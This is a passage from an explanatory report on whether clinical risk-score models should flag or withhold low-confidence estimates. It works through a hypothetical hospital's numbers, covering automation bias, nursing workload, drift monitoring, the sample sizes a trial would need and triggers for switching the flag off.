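|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians without a model | 41 | 56 | 27.4 |
| Clinicians who see the score | 35 | 77 | 16.2 |
| Clinicians told that the score is withheld | 35 | 57 | 20.5 |
| Nobody: the hospital calls all 200 | 60 | 140 | 25.0 |

At these rates, withholding the score saves about 20 unnecessary calls but catches no more returning patients. Avoiding those calls is a small gain. With sepsis, a false alarm can mean needless antibiotics, but a missed case can be fatal, so a hospital would care more about reducing missed cases, which withholding the score didn't do in this example.

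The table also makes abstention look better than it should, because about nine in ten of the scores withheld in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* were wrong. Only half of the invented hospital's flagged estimates are wrong, and clinicians lose the benefit of any correct score that is withheld.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. In the experiment, the mostly wrong scores lowered clinicians' treatment accuracy by 12 percentage points, the mostly right ones raised it by 5, and withholding scores lowered it by 7. If w is the share of flagged scores that are wrong, showing them changes accuracy by

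−12w + 5(1 − w)

Showing the flagged scores is better than withholding them when fewer than 12/17 of them, or about 71%, are wrong. If half are wrong, showing them would lead to a loss of 3.5 points, compared with 7 for withholding them. The calculation assumes that one set of scores is all wrong, that the other is all right, and that the effects carry over between easy and hard cases. The 7-point loss was also not statistically significant. Even so, the calculation suggests that a hospital should hide scores only if its flag is very good at finding wrong ones.

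Supporters reply that training may help, because clinicians who had used decision support before did not lose accuracy when the model abstained. They add that the hospital could replace clinicians' judgement with a default of calling every flagged patient. Calling all 200 has a higher net benefit than either way of using the model with clinicians, because 30% of these patients come back, but it takes about 88 more calls than clinicians who see the score would make. No study of a hospital risk score has directly tested how a third design, which leaves the score on the screen with a warning, affects decisions.

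### Do staff relax about unflagged patients?

In the invented hospital, 90 of the 800 unflagged patients come back, as do 60 of the flagged patients. If the flag helped staff catch five more of the 60, but staff missed five more of the 90 because those patients had no flag, the hospital would catch no more patients overall. Missing those five would lower the share of returning unflagged patients whom staff catch by less than six percentage points.

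In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, clinicians who knew that the model sometimes abstained were slightly more accurate on the patients whose scores it did show than clinicians who saw every score (83% against 81%). This is mild evidence that abstention doesn't make clinicians less careful with the remaining scores. But 91% of those scores were right, so a clinician who stopped checking them would rarely have been misled. In the electrocardiogram study, clinicians did worse when the algorithm showed high certainty, which suggests that they may check confident predictions less carefully.

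Shashikumar and colleagues argue for flags because a record with many gaps can produce a low score, which can give staff false confidence. Marking the record as indeterminate removes that reassurance. The argument applies only to flagged patients, so it does not cover the invented hospital's 40 returning patients who had low scores and no flag.

To keep staff from relying too much on unflagged scores, the hospital could add a note to the work list saying that the check covers missing data and unusual records and does not confirm the score. A nurse could also review a random 5% of the 650 unflagged patients with low scores. For every 1,000 discharges, those 32 or so reviews would include only about two patients who return, so they would keep staff alert but would be too few to measure the problem. Measuring it requires a comparison with wards that have no flag.

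### Can the hospital afford the work?

If each review takes a nurse 10 minutes, the 200 reviews per 1,000 discharges take 33 hours. The 250 follow-up calls that the score already prompts take 83 hours at 20 minutes each, so the reviews add 40% to the nurses' work. If the nurses get no extra time, some of the time for reviews will come out of the calls.

Flagging is harder to justify for scores that update every hour. In intensive care, COMPOSER rejected about a quarter of hours without sepsis as indeterminate, which is about five patients at any time in a 20-bed unit. If every indeterminate hour produced a message, the unit would have about six interruptions an hour, as many as the baseline network's false alarms caused. Sending a single message for each patient, and only when an important result has been missing for several hours, would greatly reduce the interruptions.

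Hospitals can also adjust the cut-off so that the number of flags fits the staff available. But then flagging depends partly on staffing, and unreliable estimates could go unflagged during a winter with more sick patients or a shortage of nurses. Shashikumar and colleagues mention a central team that monitors the model's output as an extra check alongside normal care. That would reduce the work for bedside nurses, but the team also costs money, and someone still has to see the patient.

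### Does it stay true?

The flag has to keep working as patients, tests and treatments change. Shashikumar and colleagues trained a version of COMPOSER on data up to March 2019, and it performed well on patients from August 2019 to February 2020. The test period ended just before COVID-19 reached most hospitals. Amusa and colleagues describe a different sepsis alert that fired 43% more often during the pandemic, until the hospital temporarily switched it off.

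The share of patients flagged is the easiest measure to monitor because it doesn't require outcome data. Suppose the invented hospital discharges 1,000 patients a month and normally flags 20%. If the true rate stays at 20%, the monthly rate should almost always fall within three standard deviations, or between about 16% and 24%. If the true rate rose to 25%, a monthly check would detect the increase about four times in five. A weekly check on 250 patients has wider limits, about 12% to 28%, and would detect it only about 15% of the time in any one week.

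The flag rate can stay steady even when the model is failing, because a change in treatment can make its predictions wrong without lowering its confidence. To catch this, the hospital has to compare risk estimates with outcomes separately for flagged and unflagged patients. For readmission, the outcomes aren't known for 30 days, and follow-up calls that prevent readmissions distort the comparison.

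Hospitals should also record what reviewers decide. Nonalgorithmic gives an example from WISeR, a Medicare pilot in which AI helps to screen requests for treatment before Medicare agrees to pay. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the share rose to 84% after human review, so reviewers approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. The public knows this only because the government kept records and a lawsuit led to their release. If a hospital's records show that nurses almost always follow the withheld score, its reviews add little. If nurses often depart from the score, the hospital can use patient outcomes to check whether their decisions were more accurate.

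From 28 December 2026, US certification will no longer require developers to monitor their predictive tools after launch. A small hospital may then have neither a supplier that monitors the flag nor enough patients to monitor it alone. The practical solution is for a network of hospitals to share the work, pooling the analysis while keeping separate results for each site.

### A trial that would test the case

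The evaluation could start with a *silent run*, in which the model computes scores and flags for real patients but staff don't see the flags. Six months at the invented hospital would cover 6,000 discharges and about 1,200 flagged patients, of whom about 360 would return. The hospital would learn whether flagged estimates are less reliable in each group, how many flags staff would face, and whether enough flagged patients return to justify calling them all. The silent run would cost little, and if flagged estimates were no less reliable than the rest, the hospital could end the project before spending more.

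A silent run can't show how staff react, so the next stage is a randomised comparison. The hospital should randomise whole wards with their own staff, as some trials of early warning alerts have done. If it randomised individual patients, a nurse who sees flags on some patients may relax about all the others, including those in the group without flags, and the comparison would hide the harm. Staff in one group of wards would see every score unmarked, staff in a second would see low-confidence scores with a warning, and staff in a third would see a message in place of those scores. The computer would still calculate and store the flag in every ward, so that researchers could compare flagged patients with those who would have been flagged in the unmarked wards.

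Researchers should count outcomes for all patients. The validation of Epic's second sepsis model left out patients without a usable score, and COMPOSER's San Diego evaluation left out patients without sepsis.

Counting every patient requires a larger trial. The figures below assume 80% power, a 5% significance level and a hospital like the hypothetical one. They ignore the similarity of patients within a ward, and accounting for it would raise every figure.

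| Question | Discharges needed in each group |
|---|---|
| Does the flag raise the share of flagged returning patients who get a call from 59% to 69%? | about 6,000 |
| Does the same gain show up among all returning patients, where it is only 4 points? | about 16,000 |
| Is withholding scores no more than 5 points worse than showing them, for flagged returning patients? | about 25,000 |
| Does the flag reduce readmissions? | more than 700,000 |

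The last figure is so large because six more calls to returning patients per 1,000 discharges would prevent at most one or two readmissions, if 27% of readmissions are preventable. A readmission trial would therefore have to measure decisions, and it would need several hospitals. Counting calls to returning patients would slightly understate the benefit of the better design, because a patient whom a call keeps at home is not counted. A sepsis trial could measure more direct outcomes, such as time to antibiotics and deaths, although sepsis is rarer.

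Before the trial starts, the hospital should write down what would make it switch the flag off. For the invented hospital, reasonable triggers would be:

| Signal | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly flag rate | Below 16% or above 24% | Check the incoming data, and pause the flag if the cause is unclear after a week |
| Flagged patients reviewed before discharge | Below 80% for two weeks | Stop withholding scores until staffing recovers |
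| Returning patients missed, flagged wards against unflagged | 10 points worse at a planned interim check | Switch the flag off |
| Errors in one patient group | Higher among unflagged than flagged patients for three months | Switch the flag off for that group |

The values are a starting point, and clinicians should set their own based on the harm each mistake could cause. The hospital also has to decide in advance what staff will see if the flag is switched off. Unmarked scores would include the estimates that the flag was meant to warn staff about, so for patients whose estimates were unreliable in the silent run, a fixed rule such as calling all of them may be safer.
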